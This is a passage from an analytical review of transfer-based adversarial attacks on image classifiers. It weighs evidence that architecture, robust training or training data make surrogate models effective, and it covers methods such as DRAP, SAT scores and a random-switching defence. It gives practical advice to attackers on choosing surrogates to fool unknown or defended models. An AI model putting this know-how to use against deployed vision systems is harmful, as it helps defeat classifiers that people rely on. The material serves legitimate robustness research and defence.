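To test the effect of retraining, Hwang and colleagues collected many versions of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a small ViT with 16-pixel patches. Some versions differed only in their random starting weights, and some also in settings such as the learning rate. The last group differed in the whole training regime, including data augmentation and the type of supervision. The table gives each group's average score, with the equivalent transfer rate in brackets.

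| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average over all pairs of the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. An attacker with one ResNet-50 therefore gains little variety by training another from a new random start, much more by changing the training regime, and the most by changing the architecture. Hwang and colleagues conclude that designing a new architecture is a more efficient way to get a different model than retraining an old one. This is even easier for an attacker, who can download existing architectures.

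Two details strengthen this result. The 69 architectures include close relatives, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so the average for pairs from different families is probably below 15%. Training also varied more among the retrained models than among the 69. The ResNet-50 group included two models trained with about a billion unlabelled images, and the ViT-S group included one distilled model and three pretrained without labels, yet the models within each group were still more alike than models of different architectures.

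The percentages, however, are geometric means, calculated by averaging logarithms and converting back. Low values pull a geometric mean below the ordinary average. If one pair has a transfer rate of 5% and another 45%, the ordinary average is 25% but the geometric mean is 15%. The ordinary average across architectures is therefore higher than 15%, by an amount that depends on how widely the pairs vary. They probably vary more than versions of one network do, in which case the gap between 15% and 26% is somewhat exaggerated.

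A more serious problem is that the 69 models also differ in training, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. For ResNet-50, going from different starting weights to different training regimes lowers the score by 0.96, and going on to different architectures lowers it by another 0.54. If the 69 models differed in training as much as the retrained ResNets do, training would cut the transfer rate by a factor of about 2.6, and architecture by a further factor of only 1.7. That assumption is the least favourable to the case for architecture, and the exclusions make it unlikely to be quite true. But the difference between 15% and 69% can't all be due to architecture. Separating the effects of training and architecture would require testing many architectures trained with one recipe.

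A small additional test does favour architecture. Hwang and colleagues compared the 69 models with two others, a ResNeXt-50 trained with a different recipe and a distilled version of DeiT-S. Each fell into the same group as the model that shared its architecture.

### Which parts of the design matter

An attacker would like to know which architectural choices to vary. Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 components, including its basic type, first layer, activation function and method of normalization (rescaling values inside the network). They trained a regression model to predict the SAT score of each pair of models from the components in which the two differed. They then shuffled one component at a time across the data and measured how much this changed the predictions.

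The basic type of architecture (CNN, transformer, MLP-Mixer, a mixture of these, or a design found by automated search) mattered most. Input layer design and input image size mattered about as much as normalization, activation functions and attention layers. Depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately to save computation, contributed very little.

The importance of the first layer makes sense for an attack on pixels, since that layer determines how a small change enters the network. The ranking of the other components is less certain because they tend to vary together, so the regression can attribute their combined effect to any of them. For example, every model that Hwang and colleagues label a transformer uses GELU activation and layer normalization, while most of their CNNs use batch normalization.

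### What the ten groups show about "CNN" and "ViT"

Hwang and colleagues also sorted the 69 models into ten groups using only the SAT scores, which they treated as links in a network to find sets of strongly linked models. The models labelled CNN fell into seven of the ten groups and those labelled transformer into four, so neither label describes a single kind of surrogate.

The group containing ViT-S and two versions of DeiT also contains ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, which have no self-attention in the usual sense. These models all have a first layer that cuts the picture into 16-pixel squares. This is consistent with Wu and Luo's finding that attacks transfer poorly from ResNet-50 to MLP-Mixer.

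ConvNeXt-T, which Hwang and colleagues label a CNN, is in a group with Swin-T and several other transformers that process the image in stages. Like Swin, it has a first layer that divides the image into squares 4 pixels wide, and it uses the same activation function and normalization. Visformer-S and PiT are in another group, which is mostly transformers. An attacker who adds ConvNeXt to Swin to have "a CNN and a transformer" may therefore gain little.

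The ResNets are also split between groups. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are in a group of twelve, nearly all of them ResNets or close descendants. But ResNet-101-C, which differs mainly in replacing the 7×7 first layer with a stack of 3×3 filters, is in a different group that also contains a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches.

That last group is odd, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the boundaries. Hwang and colleagues set the number of groups at ten themselves, and the full table of scores shows only a weak block pattern. Some groups have an obvious theme, while others look like collections of models that fitted nowhere else. It would be safer to say that design predicts transfer and that the two family names summarize design only crudely.

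An attacker who does not know the target model wants surrogates varied enough that one of them is close to it. A ResNet-50 and a ViT-S would be a sensible first pair because they belong to different groups, but they leave eight groups without a surrogate. A third model might well be Swin-T, a transformer that belongs to neither of their groups.

### A defence that uses the same difference

Defenders can also use low transfer between architectures. Mahmood and colleagues proposed keeping two networks, a ViT and a BiT model, and choosing one at random to classify each input, so an adversarial image is only certain to succeed if it fools both. In their ImageNet results, images built on ViT-L-16 (512) always fooled that network but fooled BiT-152x4 only 26.3% of the time. Against a random choice between the two, they would succeed about 63% of the time, the average of the two rates.

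Mahmood and colleagues also considered requiring both networks to agree, which would also stop many attacks but tends to reject many clean images. Choosing one network at random avoids this problem, and the pair kept an average clean accuracy of 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on ImageNet. The defence is meant for attackers who have neither network. It doesn't stop an attacker who has both, as the group showed with a joint attack called SAGA.

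They first tested it with RayS, a query attack that uses only the final label, and allowed 10,000 queries per image. They measured robust accuracy, the share of adversarial images that the defence still classified correctly. No single network scored above 30%. The random pair raised robust accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet.

Those are large gains, but it isn't clear that architecture caused them. RayS searches for the boundary where the label changes, which requires consistent labels. A defence that switches between networks at random may give different labels for the same input, which would disrupt the search even if the two networks were similar. Comparing the pair with a random choice between two ViTs would show how much of the gain comes from switching alone.

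The second test is closer to a transfer attack. The attacker has all the CIFAR-10 training images, labels them by querying the defence, trains a surrogate on those labels and attacks the surrogate. The adversarial images still have to transfer, although the queries mean this is not a pure transfer attack. The random pair kept 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single network. The surrogate was ViT-B-32, which uses 32-pixel patches. Mahmood and colleagues report that CNN surrogates did not work as well against the pair.

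This result suggests that the attacker's choice of architecture matters, but the ViT surrogate also had the advantage of being pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the same large collection of photographs used for the networks in the defence. Smaller tests, in which the attacker had only 10% of the training pictures and attacked one network at a time, show how much this advantage can matter.

| Surrogate | Target | Robust accuracy of the target |
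|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | 22.6% |
| VGG-16 | BiT-101x3 | 66.1% |
| VGG-16 | ViT-B-16 | 79.9% |
| VGG-16 | ViT-L-16 | 84.4% |
| ViT-B-32, not pre-trained | ViT-L-16 | 92.4% |
| ViT-B-32, pre-trained | ViT-L-16 | 53.0% |

Against ViT-L-16, the ViT surrogate did better than VGG-16, a CNN, with pre-training but worse without it. The version without pre-training probably did worse because a ViT learns poorly from a few thousand small pictures, so its gradient reveals little about a well-trained ViT. A matching architecture evidently doesn't help if the surrogate hasn't learned the task well. The smaller tests included no CNN with the same pre-training, so it's unclear from them whether the pre-trained surrogate did well because it was a ViT or because it had seen the same photographs.

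The four results for VGG-16 leave a similar doubt, because they fit a split by pre-training at least as well as a split by architecture. Adversarial images made on VGG-16 transferred well to ResNet-56 and badly to both ViTs, as expected if transfer depends on architecture. But they also transferred badly to BiT-101x3, a CNN that shares the ViTs' pre-training.

Another observation by Mahmood and colleagues favours architecture. For one picture from each dataset, they plotted the label each network gave as they moved the picture along its gradient and along a random direction. ResNets, BiT models and ViTs had visibly different regions, and the ViTs tolerated random noise much better than the ResNets did. Liu and colleagues had found that the boundaries of several CNNs lined up well in similar plots. One picture per dataset can only illustrate the point, and the BiT models and the ResNets, which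 are all CNNs, also differed from each other.

### Direction

SAT gives a pair of networks one score, but an attacker transfers examples in only one direction. Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer rates of 40.8% and 9.8% between ViT-B-16 and BiT-50x1, which average 25.3% and give a score of 3.2. A pair with a rate of 25.3% in both directions would get the same score, although an attacker who held the BiT model would have a very different transfer rate.

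The average also mixes distance with general strength and weakness. In terms of the crude formula used earlier, $t_{ij} = s_i + v_j - d_{ij}$, the average of the two directions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t_{ij}+t_{ji}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_i+v_i)+\tfrac{1}{2}(s_j+v_j)-d_{ij}$$

so a low score can mean that two networks are far apart, or that both are poor surrogates and hard targets. The two BiT models that Mahmood and colleagues tested on ImageNet average 26.5% between them, while ViT-B-16 and ResNet-50 average 33.9%. By this measure a ViT and a ResNet are more alike than two BiT models, which is surely not what anyone means by similar architecture.

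Hwang and colleagues calculated a one-sided version of SAT, using only the images built on one model of each pair. They designed it to save computation, but it also provides a check on how much the averaging matters. Its correlation with the full score was 0.82. Because the one-sided score is half of the full score's average, two unrelated directions with equal spread would already give a correlation of about 0.71. Ignoring the logarithm, 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34 between the two directions. This rough calculation suggests that the full score is much less informative about a particular attack than about a pair of models.

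The direction of transfer also matters among CNNs. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, ran 14 attacks on 20 CNNs. AlexNet, an old and simple network, was the best surrogate for eight attacks and the hardest target for eight. RegNet_X_32GF, a large modern network, was the easiest target for all 14 and the worst surrogate for eight. Averaging over both directions would hide much of this difference.

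The same experiment tested whether a measure of similarity that doesn't use attacks can predict transfer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the values inside two networks to see whether both treat the same pictures as alike. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between CKA and transfer, but the test was weak because nearly all the CKA scores were close together, as were most of the transfer rates. It is also puzzling that images from several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on other networks, when attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the networks they were built for. A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network predicted transfer rates with more than 90% accuracy for the black-box attacks and for the Carlini & Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools a network. It did less well for other groups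 of attacks, and the rates it predicted well hardly varied between networks, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Comparing internal values may therefore help somewhat in picking surrogates, but measuring transfer between candidates in both directions seems the better guide.

### From different models to better attacks

Even a perfect measure of difference would not show that different surrogates make a better attack. Hwang and colleagues tested combinations of models for accuracy, not as surrogates for an attack. They averaged the logits of several models and measured how far the combination's error fell below the average error of its members. Five models from a single group reduced the error by 12.58%, five from five different groups by 14.11%, and five chosen at random by 14.01%. Choosing models from different groups helped a little, and choosing at random helped nearly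 as much, presumably because five random models seldom come from the same group.

In the appendix, Hwang and colleagues grouped the models by their lists of components instead of by measured transfer, and choosing models from different groups brought no gain. Four models from one such group reduced the error by 13.03%, and four from four groups reduced it by 12.90%. So the benefit came from choosing models with low measured transfer between them, and a description of the architectures was not a good enough substitute for that measurement.

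Variety helps when models vote on a clean image, because each can contribute its own answer and unrelated mistakes tend to cancel. But an attacker has to find one perturbation that works on all the surrogates within a single budget. The less the surrogates have in common, the harder this becomes and the more often their gradients push a pixel in opposite directions.

There is some direct evidence that variety helps attacks. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that removing one architecture family from the surrogates usually weakens the attack on the other family, although differences in training type mattered more. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the surrogates during a single attack. They compared three versions of MI-FGSM with a budget of 16, drawing on 20 CNNs of eight kinds,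 including ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets. One version used the same four CNNs at each of its ten steps, one used all 20 at every step, and one picked a new random four each time.

| Target | Same four CNNs | New four at each step | All 20 CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| ViT-B | 54.7% | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| Swin-B | 52.0% | 78.6% | 87.4% |

The random version takes the same compute per step as the fixed four, but over ten steps it uses about 18 of the 20 networks on average. All the targets classified the original pictures correctly, so errors unrelated to the attack don't inflate these rates. The gains were much larger against the transformers than against the CNN, partly because there was little room for improvement against the CNN.

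These results support the idea that using surrogates with different designs helps an attack. They count somewhat against the claim that an attacker needs a transformer to fool a transformer, since all 20 surrogates were CNNs. They also don't show whether the benefit comes from the variety of surrogates or from their number. A natural comparison would be 20 retrained copies of ResNet-50, which should help much less than 20 networks of eight kinds if architecture is what matters.

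## The case that robust training matters more than architecture

Hwang and colleagues left robust models out of their main comparison, so their ranking doesn't show whether a robust surrogate adds more variety than a new architecture does. Zheng, Wu and colleagues included robust models in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* and put training ahead of architecture. They advise an attacker who can use only a few surrogates to mix ordinarily trained and robust models before mixing CNNs and transformers.

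A slightly robust network may be a better surrogate on its own. This is easily confused with a second idea, that ordinary and robust networks may have such different weaknesses that an attacker needs both. The evidence on single surrogates came first.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied only the robustness of the surrogate, which was always a ResNet-50. Their training budget limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to a picture, not the largest change to one pixel value. One of the budgets they used was 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over a 224×224 colour picture moves each value by less than a tenth of one level out of 255. An attack that moves every value by 16 levels makes a change of length about 24.

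The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and succeeds only if the target model chooses that class. This is much harder than causing any error, and it gives cleaner results because a model seldom picks one particular wrong class out of 1,000 by accident. Springer and colleagues took 1,000 pictures, one from each ImageNet class, and gave each a different class to aim for. They ran 300 steps of an attack that combines momentum, random transformations and blurring, with a budget of 16 and the logit of the chosen class as the loss. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the surrogates.

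| Target | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robustness 0.1 | Robustness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight CNNs | 43.2 | 72.6 | 57.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Adversarial images made with a CNN can fool both a ViT and CLIP if the CNN has had a very small amount of adversarial training. Against the ViT, this training raised the success rate more than eightfold with no change of architecture. CLIP is also a transformer, but it has a different training objective: it learned to match pictures with short captions and never trained on ImageNet labels. It classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits best.

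The best amount of robustness depends on the target and the attack. The surrogate at 0.1 fooled the CNNs most often, while the one at 1 worked better on the ViT and CLIP. When Springer and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of the logit, the average success rate over the eight CNNs was higher at 1 (61.2%) than at 0.1 (53.5%). Images built on the ordinary ResNet-50 failed against targets that were themselves adversarially trained, and success rose as the surrogate became more robust.

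Springer and colleagues explain this through features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. Some features are fragile, meaning that a small perturbation can easily change them, while others hardly change. An ordinary network can rely on any mixture of the two kinds, and two ordinary networks may rely on different fragile features. The researchers suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. With more adversarial training, the surrogate starts to ignore fragile features that ordinary targets still use, so attacks on it no longer disturb those features. In support, they found that attacks on the values in a network's last layer before classification also transferred best from slightly robust surrogates.

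These results show that training can matter a great deal when architecture stays the same, but they don't show which of the two matters more. Springer and colleagues used only ResNet-50 surrogates, never a ViT, and they didn't attack several surrogates together, although they expected that to help. Awad and colleagues have since tested robust surrogates of several designs.

### Why a little robustness helps and more can hurt

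In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attribute it to two properties of the surrogate that adversarial training pushes in opposite directions.

Smoothness describes how quickly the gradient changes as the picture changes. Zhang and colleagues define it for a model $F$ as

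$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\, \ell_F(x,y)\big)\big]$$

where $\ell_F$ is the model's loss, $\nabla_x^2$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, which measures the sharpest curvature. A small $\sigma_F$ means a smooth model. An attacker's gradient on a smooth surrogate remains a good guide some distance from where it was computed, so the steps are less likely to chase small local details.

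Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the surrogate $F$ and the target $G$:

$$S(F,G) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_F\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell_G\rVert_2}$$

After a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$, the target's loss is roughly $\ell_G(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x)$. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to follow the surrogate's gradient, so the second term is large only if the target's gradient points in a similar direction.

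Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that an image fools both models, and the bound contains both properties. Similarity appears as $\sqrt{2-2S}$, the distance between the two gradients after scaling each to length one. The bound helps identify what to measure, but it probably can't predict actual transfer rates, because it uses the lowest similarity over all images, and Liu and colleagues found that even the gradients of similar CNNs are close to perpendicular on most images.

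Their measurements show that as the training budget grows, the surrogate becomes steadily smoother and its gradients steadily less like those of an ordinary target. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity only at small budgets. This fits the results of Springer and colleagues fairly well. A robust target's gradients presumably resemble those of a robust surrogate, so more adversarial training sacrifices less similarity. The gradients of a ResNet and a ViT may differ so much to begin with that there is little similarity to lose, which could explain why attacks on the ViT and CLIP worked best with a more robust surrogate than attacks on the CNNs did.

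Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that gradient similarity falls because adversarial training pictures lie outside the range of natural pictures, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target did. If so, other changes to the training data should have a similar effect. They tried four common ones: blending two pictures (Mixup), pasting part of one picture into another (CutMix), blanking out a region (Cutout), and replacing the hard labels with slightly uncertain ones (label smoothing). All four lowered gradient similarity, generally more at stronger settings, and all four produced worse surrogates. This is decent evidence that altering the training data changes the gradients, but weaker evidence that unnatural pictures are the cause, since label smoothing doesn't alter the pictures.

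Zhang and colleagues also made surrogates smoother by penalising large gradients during training, without changing the data. Their best surrogates used both a penalty on the gradient with respect to the pixels and sharpness-aware minimization, a training method for finding weights around which the loss stays low. These surrogates did better than existing ones. So adversarial training may not be the only way, or the best way, to get the benefits of a slightly robust model.

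Zhang and colleagues think that the usual way of training ViTs may limit them as surrogates, whereas Naseer and colleagues blamed the poor transfer from ViTs on weak attacks.

### Four groups of models

Zheng and colleagues move from single surrogates to sets of surrogates. They divide models into four groups by architecture and training: ordinary CNNs, robust CNNs, ordinary "metaformers" and robust metaformers. The term "metaformer" covers transformers and networks that keep a transformer's overall layout but use something simpler in place of self-attention.

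For the ImageNet experiments, they chose five surrogate models to cover the four groups. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T represent the ordinary CNNs, ViT-B the ordinary transformers, a robust ResNet-50 the robust CNNs, and a robust XCiT-S the robust transformers. They then trained each model for 40 more epochs (passes through the training data) at a fairly high, constant learning rate and saved a copy after every epoch, for a total of 200 surrogates. Copies from the same run share a design and a kind of training but behave somewhat differently, so the set also varies within each group.

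The targets were 31 other models: ten ordinary CNNs, seven ordinary transformer-type networks, ten robust CNNs and four robust transformers. The attack, called DRAP, searches for an adversarial image that fools all 200 surrogates and still fools them if the image shifts slightly.

### A bound on the target's risk

The design of DRAP comes from a theorem about how badly an adversarial image can do on unknown targets. Zheng and colleagues treat the surrogates as samples from a distribution of models $P_S$ and the targets as samples from another, $P_T$. Their loss $\ell$ measures how far the attack fails, so the attacker wants it low, the reverse of the loss $J$ in the I-FGSM formula. The risk $R_T(\hat{x})$ is the average of this loss over the targets for the adversarial image $\hat{x}$, and $\hat{R}_S(\hat{x})$ is the average over the $K$ surrogates that the attacker has. With high probability,

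$$R_T(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \hat{R}_S(\hat{x}) + \Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\rho}\hat{R}_S(\hat{x}+\eta)-\hat{R}_S(\hat{x})\Big] + \frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\Vert P_S) + c_2 r + e_K$$

The term in square brackets is sharpness, which measures how much a small change $\eta$ to the image, of length at most $\rho$, can weaken the attack on the surrogates. Sharpness is small when the loss is flat around the image. $D$ is the discrepancy between surrogates and targets, and $r$ is an upper bound on the average surrogate loss of the images considered. $c_1$ and $c_2$ are linked constants, and $e_K$ accounts for using only $K$ surrogates instead of the whole distribution.

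There are several ways to define the discrepancy. The simplest, based on total variation distance, is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \sup_{x' \in \mathcal{X}_r}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(x')] - \mathbb{E}_{P_S}[\ell(x')]\,\Big|$$

where $\mathcal{X}_r$ contains the images within the budget whose average loss on the surrogates is at most $r$. In other words, it considers only images that already work on the surrogates and asks how differently the targets can respond to them. Two models can differ in every weight and still have a small discrepancy if the same images fool both.

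An attacker should look for a flat region of low loss, which reduces the first two terms, and choose surrogates that reduce $D$. Since the targets are unknown, Zheng and colleagues recommend surrogates with varied weaknesses, so that every likely kind of target is represented. They chose their four groups because earlier work, including that of Mahmood and colleagues, had found that CNNs and transformers have different weaknesses, and because a benchmark that shares two authors with their paper had found the same for ordinary and robust models.

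The theorem proves less than this suggests. In the total variation version with $c_1 = 1$, the bound on the gap between surrogates and targets is nearly a truism, because the gap for one image can't exceed the largest gap for any such image. An attacker also can't calculate $D$ without knowing the targets.

A second version, based on the χ² divergence, seems to give a stronger reason for variety:

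$$D_{\chi^2} = \sup_{x' \in \mathcal{X}_r}\frac{\Delta^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{P_S}(\ell)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the average losses on targets and surrogates. The variance in the denominator is the variance between groups of surrogates plus the average variance within each group, so increasing either one lowers $D$. But $c_2$ must then be at least $c_1\mathrm{Var}/4m$, where $m$ is the average loss on the surrogates, so more variance also raises the term $c_2 r$. In the simplest case, where a single image determines every term, the two terms add up to

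$$\frac{\Delta^2}{c_1\mathrm{Var}} + \frac{c_1\mathrm{Var}\,r}{4m}$$

With the best choice of $c_1$, this equals $|\Delta|\sqrt{r/m}$, and the variance cancels out. Variety would then help only if it brought the surrogates' average response closer to the targets'.

The last term, $e_K$, is also a problem. It grows with the number of pixel values and shrinks with the number of surrogates. For 299×299 colour pictures and 200 surrogates, it is at least 15 whenever $\rho$ is no larger than the perturbation budget, although the risk can't exceed 1 if the loss runs from 0 to 1. The theorem also assumes independent surrogates, and 40 copies from one training run aren't independent. The bound is best read as a list of things worth controlling. It doesn't rank robust training above architecture, so that part of the advice has to come from experiments.

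### How DRAP builds an image

DRAP is a development of RAP, an earlier attack by an overlapping team. Both alternate between making the attack fail and repairing it. RAP finds one small nudge that does most to spoil the attack on all the surrogates together, then changes the image so that it works despite the nudge. DRAP finds a separate nudge $\eta_k$ for each surrogate $k$:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{\lVert\eta_k\rVert_\infty\le\rho}\;\ell\big(f_k(\hat{x}+\eta_k),\,y\big)$$

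Different surrogates have different weak spots. A small perturbation that makes the attack fail on a ResNet may have little effect on a ViT, and a single perturbation chosen as a compromise between the two would test neither properly.

DRAP uses one surrogate at a time and cycles through the five designs. For each surrogate, it first moves the image five steps, each of 0.1 out of 255, in the direction that most weakens the attack on that surrogate. It then computes the surrogate's gradient at the shifted image, adds it to a running total as MI-FGSM does, and applies the update to the image as it was before the shift. The first five cycles through the designs skip these steps so that the attack can make some initial progress. After 200 updates, DRAP has used each surrogate once and computed about 1,075 gradients, roughly as many as 200 steps of an ordinary ensemble attack on five models. It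 needs less memory because it loads only one surrogate at a time, but the attacker must first train and store all 200 surrogates.

The search for flat regions accounts for only a small part of DRAP's result. Without the nudges, DRAP's average success rate over the 31 targets fell from 46.1% to 43.6%. Most of that loss was against ordinary transformer-type networks, where the rate fell from 42.6% to 36.3%. MI-FGSM on the five original models averaged 30.1%, so the larger, more varied set of surrogates and the one-at-a-time updates together probably contribute far more.

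Separate nudges also give mixed results. When Zheng and colleagues ran the older RAP procedure with the same enlarged set of surrogates and one shared nudge, it did better than DRAP against ordinary transformer-type networks (47.0% vs. 42.6%), but DRAP did better against robust CNNs (24.9% vs. 19.9%) and robust transformers (20.2% vs. 14.3%).

### Results against transformers and robust targets

The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of four attacks that aim to cause any error. Zheng and colleagues used a budget of only 4 for these attacks, so the rates are not comparable with the earlier ones at 16. SIA applies different random transformations to different parts of the image, and CWA looks for weaknesses that the surrogates share. DRAP used all 200 surrogates, and the other attacks used the five original models.

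| Attack | Ordinary CNNs | Ordinary transformer-type | Robust CNNs | Robust transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 40.4 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| SIA | 82.9 | 49.2 | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| CWA | 59.6 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 |
| DRAP | 80.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 20.2 |

DRAP has the best overall average, at 46.2% against 45.1% for SIA, but only because it does better against robust targets. SIA is better against ordinary models, with 5 surrogates instead of 200, though the two are close on the plain ViT-S, at 40.2% for SIA and 38.8% for DRAP. The gaps are wider on CIFAR-10, where SIA reached 94.2% against ordinary transformers and DRAP 80.6%, while DRAP reached 29.4% against robust CNNs and SIA 18.3%. Attackers can also combine DRAP with random transformations. Adding DI's resizing and padding raised DRAP's rate against ordinary transformer-type networks on ImageNet to 56.6%.

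Most of the errors that robust targets make under attack are probably errors they also make on clean images. One robust ResNet-50 misclassified between 39.6% and 43.4% of the images under 16 of the 20 attacks, and so many different attacks are unlikely to work equally well. DRAP reached 51.4% on the same model, so its real effect may be only about ten percentage points.

Targeted attacks avoid most of this problem. With a budget of 16, SIA made robust CNNs predict the intended class 0.1% of the time and never succeeded against robust transformers. DRAP succeeded 13.4% of the time against robust CNNs and 11.4% against robust transformers. AdaEA, an attack that adjusts the weight given to each surrogate, did about as well on these robust targets (13.3% and 11.4%) but much worse on ordinary ones.

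SIA and most of the other failed attacks used the same two robust surrogates as AdaEA. They averaged the surrogates' logits, and the robust surrogates seem to have had almost no influence, perhaps because smoother models have smaller gradients. So an attacker may need robust surrogates to fool robust targets, but including them isn't enough.

### What happens when one group is missing

Zheng and colleagues tested whether all four groups are necessary by removing one group's surrogates at a time and measuring success against targets from that group.

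| Surrogates removed | Success on matching targets, all groups present | After removal | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNNs | 80.3% | 47.8% | 32.5 |
| Ordinary transformer-type | 42.6% | 35.2% | 7.4 |
| Robust CNNs | 24.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |
| Robust transformers | 20.2% | 16.6% | 3.6 |

Removing half of a group's surrogates made little difference, and keeping even a quarter of them worked much better than keeping none. An attacker can therefore save effort by keeping a few models from every group.

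The evidence for putting training first comes from how removing some surrogates affected attacks on other kinds of targets. Removing ordinary surrogates of one architecture usually also lowered success against ordinary models of the other. But removing ordinary surrogates had little effect on success against robust targets, and vice versa. Zheng and colleagues conclude that CNNs and transformers with the same kind of training share some weaknesses, while ordinary and robust models share few.

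That inference is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test the advice itself. Zheng and colleagues never removed both robust groups, both ordinary groups, every CNN or every transformer, so their results don't directly compare losing a training type with losing a family. The largest loss by far, 32.5 points, came from removing the ordinary CNNs while ViT-B was still in the set, so the ViT evidently couldn't take their place even though it was also ordinarily trained. Part of that loss may be due to the group's size, since it held 80 of the 200 surrogates and each of the others held 40.

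The small losses on robust targets may also be a large share of DRAP's effect there. If robust transformers misclassify about 12% of the images whatever the attacker does, DRAP adds about 8 points, and removing the robust transformer surrogates eliminated 3.6 of those points. Design also matters among robust models. DRAP's advantage over I-FGSM was 13.1 points on a robust XCiT-L, a larger version of one of the surrogates, but between 5.8 and 7.4 points on the three other robust transformers.

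Zheng and colleagues generally consider the exact architecture within a group secondary, but they make an exception for hybrids such as ConvNeXt. A single ConvNeXt-T did about as well as separate ordinary CNN and transformer surrogates used together. They call such hybrids "two-in-one" surrogates and recommend them to attackers with little computing power. The ConvNeXt-T result agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding that the model behaves more like Swin than like a ResNet.

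But Zheng and colleagues count ConvNeXt-T, a hybrid, as a CNN. It stayed in the set when they removed the ordinary transformer surrogates and could compensate for the missing ViT, which may be why the loss was only 7.4 points. When they removed the ordinary CNNs, they removed ConvNeXt-T too. A clearer test would leave ConvNeXt-T out altogether.

### Choosing just two surrogates

One set of results in the appendix is close to a direct test of the advice. Zheng and colleagues ran DRAP with two surrogate designs instead of five to compare it with some older attacks. One pair mixed training types and the other mixed architecture families. All other settings were the same, including 40 copies of each model and 80 updates. The rates are percentages.

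| Targets | ResNet-50 and robust ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNNs | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary transformer-type | 21.4 | 37.0 |
| Robust CNNs | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| Robust transformers | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| All 31 models | 36.8 | 39.1 |

Here the pair with the ViT is better against both ordinary groups, which goes against the advice to mix training types first. Against the plain ViT-S, it succeeds 40.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the two ResNets. The robust ResNet-50 is better against both robust groups, where the pair with the ViT causes hardly any errors beyond those that these models probably make anyway.

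The overall ranking depends on the mix of targets, and 14 of the 31 (45%) are robust models. If the balance within each kind stayed the same, the pair of ResNets would do better overall only when robust models made up more than about 63% of the targets. The ViT is therefore the better choice for an attacker who expects mostly ordinary targets, and the robust ResNet is better for one who expects a defended model.

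The robust ResNet-50 in this test was probably much more robust than the slightly robust ones Springer and colleagues used. Their results suggest that a slightly robust ResNet-50 would do much better against ordinary ViTs, perhaps well enough to beat the mixed pair on all 31 targets, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test one.

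## The case for different training data and training objectives

An attacker could also vary surrogates by training them on different images or for a different task. Like adversarial training, this changes what a network learns without changing its architecture. The argument is that a network's weaknesses depend on the patterns it has learned to use, which in turn depend on its training data and task. If so, two ViTs of identical design could make different mistakes, and a ViT and a CNN trained on the same images could make similar ones.

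Training can differ in the pictures used, their number, and the objective, which is the task the network learns. An ordinary classifier learns to predict labels that people have assigned. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. In contrastive learning, which needs neither labels nor captions, the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. In masked reconstruction, it learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

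The web has hundreds of millions of captioned images, whereas labelling images takes human work. Models trained on captions have therefore usually been trained on more images, and different ones, than models trained on labels. In tests by Springer and colleagues, CLIP was much harder to fool than a ViT, but the cause could be the use of captions, the choice of images or the number of images.

### Networks that share their pre-training

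Mahmood and colleagues also measured transfer on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8. Their ViTs and BiT models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Their ResNets were trained only on CIFAR-10, which has just 50,000 training images. The BiT models share an architecture family with the ResNets and a pre-training dataset with the ViTs.

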